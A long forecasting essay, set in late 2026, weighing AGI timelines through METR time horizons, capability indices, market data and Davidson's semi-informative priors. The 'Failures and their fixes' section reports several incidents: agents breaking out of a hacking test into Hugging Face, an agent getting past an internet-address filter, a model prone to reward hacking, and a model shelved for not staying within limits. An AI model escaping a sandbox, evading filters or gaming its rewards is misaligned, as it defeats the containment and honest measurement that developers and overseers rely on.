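The best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled human. METR, a non-profit research group, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays experienced programmers and other specialists to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It runs each model six times on every task, fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

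On this scale, METR (2026) put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released late in 2025, at 320 minutes. In May 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 89 days since 2024.

METR warns in a notice on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. A time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate drops to half. To find it, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model usually fails, and it was running out of them. In January its set had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on 5 of those and estimated the rest. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that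 its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

METR has since added much longer tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a news report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. If the new tasks are comparable with the old ones, progress was near the top of her range.

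Outsiders have tested how much these numbers depend on METR's choices. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A model could therefore jump from 3 minutes to 30 with little real improvement, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes far more. This means some of the early growth was easier than it looked, which makes the recent growth more impressive by comparison.

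The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines the results of many tests into one score. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024 by Epoch's estimate, and by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's own version. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR tested, a gain of about five points corresponded to a doubling of the horizon at 80% success. At that ratio, the two estimates imply a doubling every 4.3 or 3.7 months, close to METR's figure.

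The strongest claim of acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there and reported on 5 November that the company's scores on its version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the finding). METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors.)

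Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most useful, saying it could help competitors. The acceleration also depends on three models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger thezvi finds the report convincing but accepts, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further doubts that METR itself raised. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast. Naam adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs.

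A model's score can also depend on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its standard software and at 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's methods for managing the model's memory. The lower score is fairer for comparing companies, but the higher one may better indicate what a customer could get the system to do, if the same software helps with other work.

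Nobody knows which time horizon or index score would amount to AGI, whereas battery prices had a target of about $100 per kWh. The record is also shorter than it looks, because METR published its first time horizons in March 2025 and calculated the values for earlier years retrospectively.

### What AI has demonstrated

In mathematics, AI systems now perform at a level that few people can match. The best AI score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's hardest set of research-level problems, was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

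thezvi's *AI #196* later reported an even larger claim, that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic reportedly cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This is one commentator's account and needs confirmation. Earlier in the autumn, the AI critics Gebru and Bender had argued in *「超知能」近づく？* that the summer's mathematical results were less novel than the companies made them seem. A confirmed proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be hard to dismiss that way, but it would still be a success in the field where computers can check answers most completely.

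Results are much weaker where people have to judge the work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents, which are AI models that act on their own over many steps, on the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

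OpenAI's staff report the same division of labour. They say people still supplied most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, though some specialists in the first stage of training developed ideas with an AI agent. One of them believed he was still better at choosing which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

The definition of AGI also includes cost, which few tests measure. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had made 82 improvements, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human effort, then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, managed about 1% and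 1.5%. AI was better value than a person for budgets up to a threshold of at most $3,300, and worse value above it. The human cost is very uncertain and newer models may do better, but the experiment suggests that AI is cheaper than people for quick improvements and more expensive for hard ones.

### Chips from games and text from the web

AI's developers borrowed two of its main components. Nvidia and its competitors developed graphics chips for video games, which require many simple calculations at once. Neural networks need the same kind of arithmetic, so researchers could use hardware whose development gamers had paid for. The other component was text. People had written billions of web pages for one another, and companies training language models could collect them without paying anyone to write them.

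Both components had been holding AI back, so they are more like the laptop battery than the grid fin. But AI companies no longer rely on other customers to pay for better chips. They now finance most of the improvement themselves, much as fusion companies have to finance their own magnets. Fortune reports that data centres accounted for $89 billion of Nvidia's $96.2 billion in revenue for the quarter to 26 July 2026, so gamers and other buyers paid for less than a tenth. Chips would improve more slowly if AI companies stopped buying them.

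The scarce component may now be reliable scores for good judgement, which no other industry mass-produces. Companies trained recent models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earned good scores. This works well for code and mathematics because software can do the scoring. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where the result may take years to become clear and experts may disagree about it.

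METR saw no sign at Anthropic that a shortage of computing power, data or new methods would stop progress in the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in this conclusion, and it changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the investigation.

### A large market with doubtful figures

Many people pay for AI that falls well short of AGI. An OpenAI researcher pointed out, in a post reproduced in thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, that GPT-6.2 Astra is available for $20 a month. The size of the market is harder to establish. In September Axios reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Less than seven weeks earlier, other reports had put it just above $40 billion. Either revenue grew extraordinarily fast or the sources were counting different things. Reuters reported, from a single source,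 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

Both companies' figures are also projections, usually a recent month's figure multiplied by twelve. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, so investors will get audited accounts. Even if the reported numbers were far too high, the interim market would still be much larger than any that dictation software or the Tesla Roadster had.

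AI use is spreading more slowly than AI revenue is growing. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American businesses using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question. This growth is steady, but more than three-quarters of businesses still reported no use, and the share doesn't measure how much work the others give to AI.

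Evidence on what users produce is more discouraging. In a study MIT Sloan reported on in September, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads. Programmers have to review, test and combine code before releasing it, and AI apparently sped up those steps less. Some of the extra code may also have had little value.

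AI companies are heavy users of their own products. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October its median researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices, up 62% from September, and that the top tenth each used at least $23,000 a day. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would trade to keep the agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers are some evidence that the tools are useful, though the trades were hypothetical.

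The sale of current models also helps AI companies pay for research on better ones, as commercial launches did for SpaceX.

### Failures and their fixes

A model that completes a task half the time is of limited use to someone who cannot tell which half. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, makes this objection to METR's chart, and the curve METR fits shows how much it matters. In a simplified form, the chance that a model completes a task is

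P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, that means b is 1, and the curve gives these task lengths for higher success rates.

| Success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
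| 90% | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 95% | 51 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes |

The last three rows are extrapolations. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, but it expects the trend to be similar. If so, the 99% horizon would grow from 10 minutes to 16 hours in 6.6 doublings, or a little over two years at four months per doubling. Unreliability would then be a temporary problem, and Marcus's objection would be much weaker. This conclusion assumes that horizons at high success rates grow as fast as those at average ones.

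OpenAI's records of its own research suggest that they may not. The first two rows below are the company's estimates of how often agents finished real tasks without help. The other two come from fitting the same curve to those estimates, assuming typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
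| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Two figures per month are a weak basis for a curve, especially one that extends to tasks much shorter than those measured. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Naam also gets 16 minutes for the 80% horizon, using OpenAI's success rates for each task length and adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools. He puts Google's figure at about nine minutes. He too finds that progress at 80% since June has been much slower than the trend in METR's chart.

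The gap between tests and work comes partly from how METR defines task length. It times people who are new to a task, and a specialist familiar with the project might need only a tenth as long. This explains only part of the gap, because Naam calculates that estimates based on test scores exceed the real 80% horizon at OpenAI by a factor of 33. METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that software can score all of them, that none involves dealing with other agents, and that very few penalize mistakes.

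On real work, AI's success depends on the kind of task as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Work that seems finished can also need substantial correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Users of dictation software in the 1990s had the same problem.

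A few failures look more like SpaceX's crashes, because investigators could tell what went wrong. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay inside a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and METR concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. Gebru and Bender see the year's hacking incidents as ordinary security lapses, and object that talk of runaway models shifts the blame from companies to their products. If they are right, the well-known fix is to isolate the test properly.

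OpenAI had another escape on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a filter on internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. Engineers can close that gap too, but that does not stop an agent from looking for another. Improvements also do not always last. thezvi complains that GPT-6.2 Astra often misreads what users want and is prone to reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended job. He says he had thought such problems were in the past. When SpaceX's grid fins ran out of hydraulic fluid, engineers could add more to the rocket, but developers have no equally specific remedy for reward hacking.

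### What the critics now dispute

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, still objects on technical grounds that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). Better test scores alone cannot settle this, because he could be right even if the models excel at everything the tests cover. Levinson made a similar argument about speech recognition, but the new idea that speech recognition needed fitted into the existing systems.

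Marcus accepts that Claude Mythos Preview is very good at coding compared with earlier models, but he says that the chart covers only software and that much of the recent gain probably came from adding ordinary programs, such as code interpreters and checkers, to the language model. The source of the gain matters for theories of how intelligence works, but it matters less for forecasting AGI, because the definition used here allows AGI to be any kind of software, including a language model with tools.

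Brooks's published doubts are mainly about slow deployment and robots' clumsy hands. Clumsy hands would not rule out AGI, which concerns cognitive tasks, but slow deployment would delay its routine use.

Other critics object to the measurements. Naam claims only that AI does much less research than the charts imply, not that it cannot do research. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more open-ended tasks, said he was not surprised that models fell short on them, and asked for much more work of this kind. In April, Lee (2026) questioned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical accident.

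Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that a few people who had doubted the more extreme predictions partly changed their minds in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. But informed critics of AI have not shifted from saying "it cannot work" to saying "it will lose money", as critics of reusable boosters had by 2012. People still make both objections, as Pierce did in his 1969 letter on speech recognition.

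### Rivals and their money

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Not all of that is for AI. By comparison, SpaceX spent roughly $1 billion developing reusable rockets. The leading AI companies are also pursuing much the same approach, and their products are close in quality. At the end of November, several leading models tied at 62 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to thezvi, though Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led at its most expensive setting.

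Companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are somewhat behind. In September the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed the best open-weight score on an earlier version of the same index, 46.3, when Claude Opus 5.5 had 58. Two other Chinese models were within about two points of Xiaomi's. The lag in time is uncertain because index points do not convert neatly into months. But several companies with less money can evidently make similar progress, as Chinese launch companies eventually did with boosters.

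Spending on this scale shows that companies believe in the approach, and perhaps that each fears being left behind. But investment by rival companies was a poor predictor of progress in hydrogen cars and robotaxis.

### An uncertain finish and a voluntary delay

In December 2015 anyone watching could see that the Falcon 9 booster had landed upright. AGI has no equally visible sign of success. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra has reached the top of the ARC-AGI-3 test, while the ARC Prize Foundation says it is not claiming that the model is AGI. Even for the narrower goal of human parity in speech recognition, Microsoft and IBM disagreed about how well people transcribed speech. To judge whether AGI had been reached, people would have to agree on which tasks to include, which humans to use for comparison and how much failure to accept.

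The first demonstration might also happen out of public view. By October, Anthropic had trained three models that were better than anything it had released. Outsiders know of them mainly because the company gave METR access, which the company still controls.

AI developers can also choose to wait, which had no real parallel in the three histories. SpaceX stopped landing attempts in 2015 because a rocket had failed, and carmakers held back electric cars because they would lose money. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. In late September OpenAI said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the October release of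 GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, that model had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits.

These delays have been short. GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale by the end of November, about two months after OpenAI shelved its predecessor. A longer slowdown would probably need competitors to agree. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a voluntary global slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Trump and Jensen Huang of Nvidia did not. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that Amodei has since published a second essay on the subject and that OpenAI will allow some form of outside evaluator inside the company.

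A forecast has to separate when a company could build AGI from when it chooses to finish or release it. The historical lead times include delays caused by accidents, bankruptcies and policy changes, but none caused by leading developers slowing down because their product worked too well.

### A verdict on each sign

Two of the verdicts below are close calls. The agreed measures would count as fully present if the reconstructed scores from 2019 onwards were acceptable, but the rule that excludes them also excluded the early record of lithium-ion prices. Near-misses could count as absent, as they did for speech recognition, but "unmeasurable" seems more accurate because nobody can say that an attempt fell just short without an agreed definition of success.

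| Sign | Verdict for AI in December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed measure | Partly present | Scores rise steadily on shared scales, but the published record is short and no score marks AGI |
| Working demonstration | Absent | No system does virtually every cognitive task, and judgement is a clear weakness |
| Borrowed component | Present | Games paid for the chips and web users wrote the text, though AI companies now pay for most chip development |
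| Interim product | Present | Customers choose to pay for partial versions on a very large scale |
| Explained near-misses | Unmeasurable | Some failures have specific fixes, but there is no agreed goal to fall just short of |
| Change in objections | Absent | Informed critics still dispute whether the method can work |
| Rivals' money | Present | Several companies are spending heavily on the same approach |

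## How should a long wait and the visible signs be combined into a forecast for AI?

A likelihood ratio is how much more often a sign appears before success than before continued failure. To use it, a forecaster needs a starting probability to adjust. For AGI, that probability can come from how long people have tried without success and how long comparable projects took.

### Laplace's rule of succession

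The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. His rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After s successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

For a goal that nobody has met, s is zero and the chance is 1/(n + 2). AI research began as a field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Counting that year, researchers had gone 70 years without building AGI by the start of 2026. Laplace's rule then gives a 1 in 72 chance that they build it in 2026 and about a 12% chance that they build it by the end of 2035.

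Applied in 1956, before any trials, the rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. Davidson (2021) points out in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* that ambitious research projects almost never succeed so quickly. Because the rule starts much too high, its estimate is still too high after decades of failure. The rule leaves out what we already know about similar cases. Open Philanthropy, the funder that published his work, compares this to seeing a month-old building and expecting it to stand for about another month, even though buildings usually last for many years.

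The answer also depends on the unit of time. If each trial lasts two years, the chance of AGI in the first decade is 83%, and if each lasts a month, it is 99%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) proposed a correction in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. For a goal still unmet after n years of trying, the chance of success in the next m years becomes m/(n + m), whatever the unit. This gives a 12.5% chance of AGI by the end of 2035. The corrected rule is still too optimistic, because after a single year of trying it would have given a 91% chance of AGI in the next ten.

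### Davidson's generalisation

Davidson's solution was to let the forecaster choose the starting chance. His formula for the expected chance of success in the next year is

1 / (N + n/v).

Here 1/N is the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year of effort, and n is the number of failed years so far. The number of "virtual successes", v, sets how much weight the first-trial probability carries against those failed years. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1.

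Suppose the yearly chance of success starts at 1 in 100 and 50 years of failure follow. If v is 0.1, the yearly chance falls to 1 in 600. Davidson considers this far too large a change, since 50 failures are not very surprising when the yearly chance is 1 in 100. If v is 10, the chance falls only to 1 in 105. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1, and if v is 1, the chance falls to 1 in 150.

Setting v to 1 also makes the arithmetic simple. The chance of at least one success in the next m years is

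m / (N + n + m − 1).

At the start, when n is zero, this gives a 50% chance of success within N − 1 years. A forecaster who thinks a project has a 50% chance of taking less than a century should therefore set N at about 100.

### Which past projects resemble AGI?

The forecast then depends on N. Davidson considered four reference classes and gave most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious research field is trying to build. He lists his examples in a supplement, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*. The list has ten entries, but one contains two genetics milestones. Counting those separately gives eleven examples with a median of 75 years, as he reports.

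| Advance | Period | Years |
|---|---|---|
| From knowing nothing of the strong nuclear force to the atomic bomb | 1930–1945 | 15 |
| From not knowing DNA's role to understanding how it makes proteins | 1927–1957 | 30 |
| Most of today's classes of antibiotics | 1900–1962 | 62 |
| From no powered flight to the Moon landing and the jumbo jet | 1900–1969 | 69 |
| From the first general-purpose computer to 3 billion internet users | 1945–2015 | 70 |
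| The standard model of particle physics | 1895–1970 | 75 |
| Electrification of the United States and Britain | 1880–1960 | 80 |
| From the first list of chemical elements to the periodic table | 1789–1871 | 82 |
| From not knowing DNA's role to editing it in living cells | 1927–2020 | 93 |
| From the first solar panel to 2.6% of the world's electricity | 1881–2017 | 136 |
| From the first commercial steam engine to 80% of American power | 1712–1860 | 148 |

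Taken at face value, these times suggest a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50. Davidson's optimistic estimate is 1/50, or roughly an even chance of success in the first 50 years. His conservative estimate is 1/300, or a 25% chance in the first century. Part of the difference comes from his dividing the probability by three to correct for selection. He chose the examples because they had succeeded, and he warns that the list leaves out many failed projects, which AGI might resemble more closely. He also thought AGI might be harder than anything on the list, and that goals announced in advance may succeed less often than open-ended exploration.

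The list has another weakness, which works in the opposite direction. Many of the periods end with wide use, whereas Davidson's forecast is about when AGI is first developed. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, three years into the 69-year period the table gives for flight, and the solar panel already worked when its 136-year period began. Researchers in 1945 were also not trying to put 3 billion people online. The list is better evidence that research can transform a field within a century than of how long a stated goal takes to achieve.

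The other three classes gave broadly similar answers. Davidson counted only two technologies that transformed work and society, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, and derived an upper limit of 1/130 from their rarity. He derived a second limit, of about 1/100, by reasoning that researchers are pursuing many transformative technologies and will not achieve most of them soon. Famous mathematical conjectures have about a 1/170 chance of being solved in any given year. That class has the best data but resembles AGI the least. Davidson settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central figure of 1/300, so 1/50 is outside his preferred range. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) notes that the choice of these classes greatly affects the result.

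### The starting figure for AGI

The table applies the formula from the start of 2026, with 70 failed years, v at 1 and a period of ten years. (Davidson starts counting at the end of 1956, which would make it 69 years and change almost nothing.)

| Chance in the first year of effort | Yearly chance after 70 failures | AGI by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/72 | 12% |
| 1/50 | 1/120 | 7.8% |
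| 1/100 | 1/170 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 1/370 | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1070 | 0.9% |

The long wait matters much less than sceptics of AGI suppose. Seventy years of failure cut Laplace's starting chance of 1/2 a year by a factor of 36, but they cut a starting chance of 1/300 by only about a fifth. Anyone who thought AGI would take centuries should not be surprised that it has not arrived after 70 years. Davidson concludes that past failure is a good reason to doubt very high forecasts but cannot by itself justify very low ones. A forecast of 1% has to rest mainly on an initial belief that AGI was extremely hard.

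The exception is someone who thinks AGI may be impossible, because failure is then also evidence that it is impossible. Davidson tried a 20% chance of impossibility in 1956. If the starting chance of AGI, assuming it is possible, was 1/100, the probability that it is impossible rises to 29% by 2020, and the forecast for 2036 is 6.3%. If the starting chance was 1/10, the years of failure are stronger evidence of impossibility, so that probability rises to 67% and the forecast is slightly lower, at 5.9%.

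Davidson's central forecast, made with data to the end of 2020, was an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. This is higher than a forecast based only on the years that have passed, because he also considered how fast research was growing. AGI did not arrive by the end of 2025, which he had calculated would lower the central figure from 8.0% to 4.6%. But his central case also assumed that spending on computation for a single system would reach $1 billion by 2036 and then stop growing. That assumption looks far too low, since four companies plan to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. Correcting it would raise the figure again.

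### A back-test on boosters

Reusable boosters offer a way to try the formula on a case whose outcome is known. The count can start in 1969, when the Space Task Group recommended a reusable launch system. By the start of 2015 there had been 46 failed years. With N at 50, the more optimistic of the two estimates, the chance of a landing within five years was

5 / (50 + 46 + 5 − 1) = 5%.

SpaceX landed a booster that December. Anyone who knew of the earlier soft descents to the ocean should have given a much higher probability than 5%.

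Part of the error could come from counting years such as 1975, when hardly anyone was trying to land an orbital booster. Davidson defines a trial as a year of sustained effort, so those years should not count. But counting only ten years of effort raises the forecast to only 7.8%, because the starting estimate of 1/50 keeps it low. Most of the missing information was in the ocean descents, which showed that most of the return already worked. SpaceX could try the rest several times a year at little extra cost.

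Hydrogen cars show the same limitation. General Motors drove a fuel-cell van in 1966, so by the start of 2015 the wait had lasted 49 years. The formula gives a 4.9% chance of success within five years, practically the same as for boosters. The booster goal was met that year, at least as a first demonstration, while hydrogen cars are still marginal, so the length of the wait could not have distinguished the two.

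Neither case proves the formula wrong, since events given a 5% chance should happen about one time in twenty. A proper test needs many goals, including forgotten ones. Davidson suggested testing his method on the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century.

### Adding the signs

With N at 300, the odds of AGI by the end of 2035 are 10:369. If all the signs together have a likelihood ratio of 5, the odds become 50:369, a probability of about 12%. With N at 50, the same likelihood ratio raises the odds from 10:119 to 50:119, a probability of about 30%.

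| Likelihood ratio for all the signs together | Starting from 1/300 | Starting from 1/50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the signs tell us nothing) | 2.6% | 7.8% |
| 2.7 | 6.8% | 18% |
| 5 | 12% | 30% |
| 20 | 35% | 63% |

The ratio of 5 is only an illustration, and it is higher than the seven goals compared earlier would support. In that comparison, the three signs that AI clearly shows had ratios of 1.7 (a borrowed component), 1.6 (an interim product) and 1.1 (investment by rivals), which multiply to 3.0. Critics' objections have not shifted from feasibility to cost, and the absence of that sign has a ratio of about 0.9, which lowers the combined ratio to 2.7. The agreed measure is only partly present and makes almost no difference. Near-misses cannot be measured for AI, so they are left out of the calculation.

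How much the lack of a working demonstration matters depends on what is being forecast. If the forecast is about routine use, the lack counts heavily against AI, with a ratio of 0.4, and the total falls to about 1.1. If the forecast is about when AGI will first exist, as Davidson's is, the demonstration is the event being forecast, so its absence beforehand does not count against AI.

The ratio of 2.7 is only a rough estimate because it is based on so few goals. A ratio of 5 would be reasonable for someone who thinks the details of AI's progress are more encouraging than a list of present and absent signs can show. A ratio of 20 would need evidence more like the ocean descents.

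### Objections and replies

One reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* on the forum LessWrong called the method useless, arguing that research has no clear "first trial" whose chance of success anyone could sensibly estimate. Davidson agrees that a series of identical trials is not a realistic picture of research, but replies that it is a convenient way to describe how uncertain people should be about the total time needed. He adds that the unit chosen for a trial doesn't matter if the first-trial probability changes with it.

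The figures for AGI support him on the second point. A chance of 1/300 in the first year gives 25% for the first century. To get the same 25% with monthly trials, the first-trial probability has to be 1/3,589. By the start of 2026 there had been 840 failed months, and the chance of success in the next 120 is

120 / (3,589 + 840 + 120 − 1) = 2.6%,

exactly as before. The objection is stronger against the estimate of 1/300 itself, which Davidson calls highly subjective. He thinks other people could reasonably differ from him by a factor of three or more.

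Another objection is that effort and knowledge are not constant. A comment on *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that the rule treats each attempt as independent, although improving technology should make later attempts more likely to succeed. One of Davidson's answers is to count effort instead of years. Research fields typically grow by about 4% a year, so he treats each 4% increase in the number of AI researchers as one trial. If that number grows by 11% a year, each year counts as nearly three trials. This raised his central figure for 2036 from 4% to 8%. Counting computation similarly raised it to 15%, partly because he also gave some weight to a later starting date.

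His second answer is a model in which AGI requires several separate achievements, which makes success almost impossible in the early years and more likely later. He varied the number of achievements while keeping the chance of AGI in the first century the same. With the starting estimate of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4.2% for a single achievement, 5.4% for two and 6.9% for a hundred. The differences are small because the model treats the number of remaining achievements as unknown, and after several decades there might be only one left.

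In another calculation, Davidson gave each unsolved part a 50% starting chance and assumed that researchers had worked on all of them since 1956. The chance of AGI by 2036 was 20% with one part left, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. He also assumed that progress on one part is independent of progress on the others, which he calls an aggressive assumption. Even so, a forecast depends heavily on whether good research judgement is AI's last major weakness or one of several.

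The signs are not independent either. Suppose one sign appears before 80% of successes and 40% of failures, giving a ratio of 2. If a second sign always appears alongside the first, it adds no information, and the combined ratio is still 2, not 4. Interim products and rivals' money are related in this way, since a company with paying customers soon attracts competitors. Counting these two as one sign lowers the combined ratio for AI only from 2.7 to about 2.4, because the ratio for rivals' money was already close to 1.

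Davidson's framework leaves such signs out, so this problem arises only when a forecaster adds them. The forecaster can also count the same money twice, first as funding for researchers and computation, which produce more trials per year, and again as investment by rivals. A forecaster who uses Davidson's higher figures should therefore give less weight to rivals' investment.

Davidson agrees that the method ignores the most useful evidence: how close current systems are to AGI and how fast they are improving. He offers it as a starting point and says it is not much use when people can measure what fraction of the way to their goal they have come. AI developers cannot yet measure their progress this way, as battery makers could.

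### Is the predicted date still receding?

If a goal is always 20 years away, as the joke has it, the predicted date moves back one year for each year that passes. Under Davidson's formula, it moves back two years. The median remaining wait after n failed years is N + n − 1 years, so each further year of failure makes the remaining wait one year longer. Forecasters should expect the date to recede like this if they learn nothing except that the goal has not been met, so a receding date does not show that they are foolish.

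The speech researchers whom Moore and Marxer surveyed came fairly close to this, since their median date moved back 18 years between 1997 and 2009. It became earlier only in 2015, as speech recognition was coming into routine use, and by 2021 it had moved back again by nearly as many years as had passed.

The usual evidence that the predicted date of AI keeps receding is that predictions cluster about 20 years ahead. This clustering was weaker in the reanalysis that Grace published than Armstrong and Sotala had first reported. Armstrong and Sotala's collection also mixed statements by different people in different decades, which are weaker evidence than repeated answers to the same question. Some clustering would appear even if every forecaster were careful, because people who expect AGI in 20 years have more reason to publish a date than people who expect it in 200.

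AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers several times about when machines working without help will do every task better and more cheaply than people. On the website Metaculus, volunteers forecast many things, including when the first general AI system will be announced. The AI Futures Project, a small group whose best-known forecaster is Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress, in April 2025.

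| Forecaster | Earlier median | Later median | Time between | Movement of the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2061 (2016) | 2060 (2022) | 6 years | 1 year earlier |
| AI Impacts | 2060 (2022) | 2047 (2023) | just over 1 year | 13 years earlier |
| AI Impacts | 2047 (2023) | 2042 (December 2024) | about 14 months | 5 years earlier |
| Metaculus | 2031 (December 2024) | October 2032 (July 2026) | 19 months | 10 to 21 months later |
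| Kokotajlo | 2028 (April 2025) | about 2030 (November 2025) | 7 months | about 2 years later |

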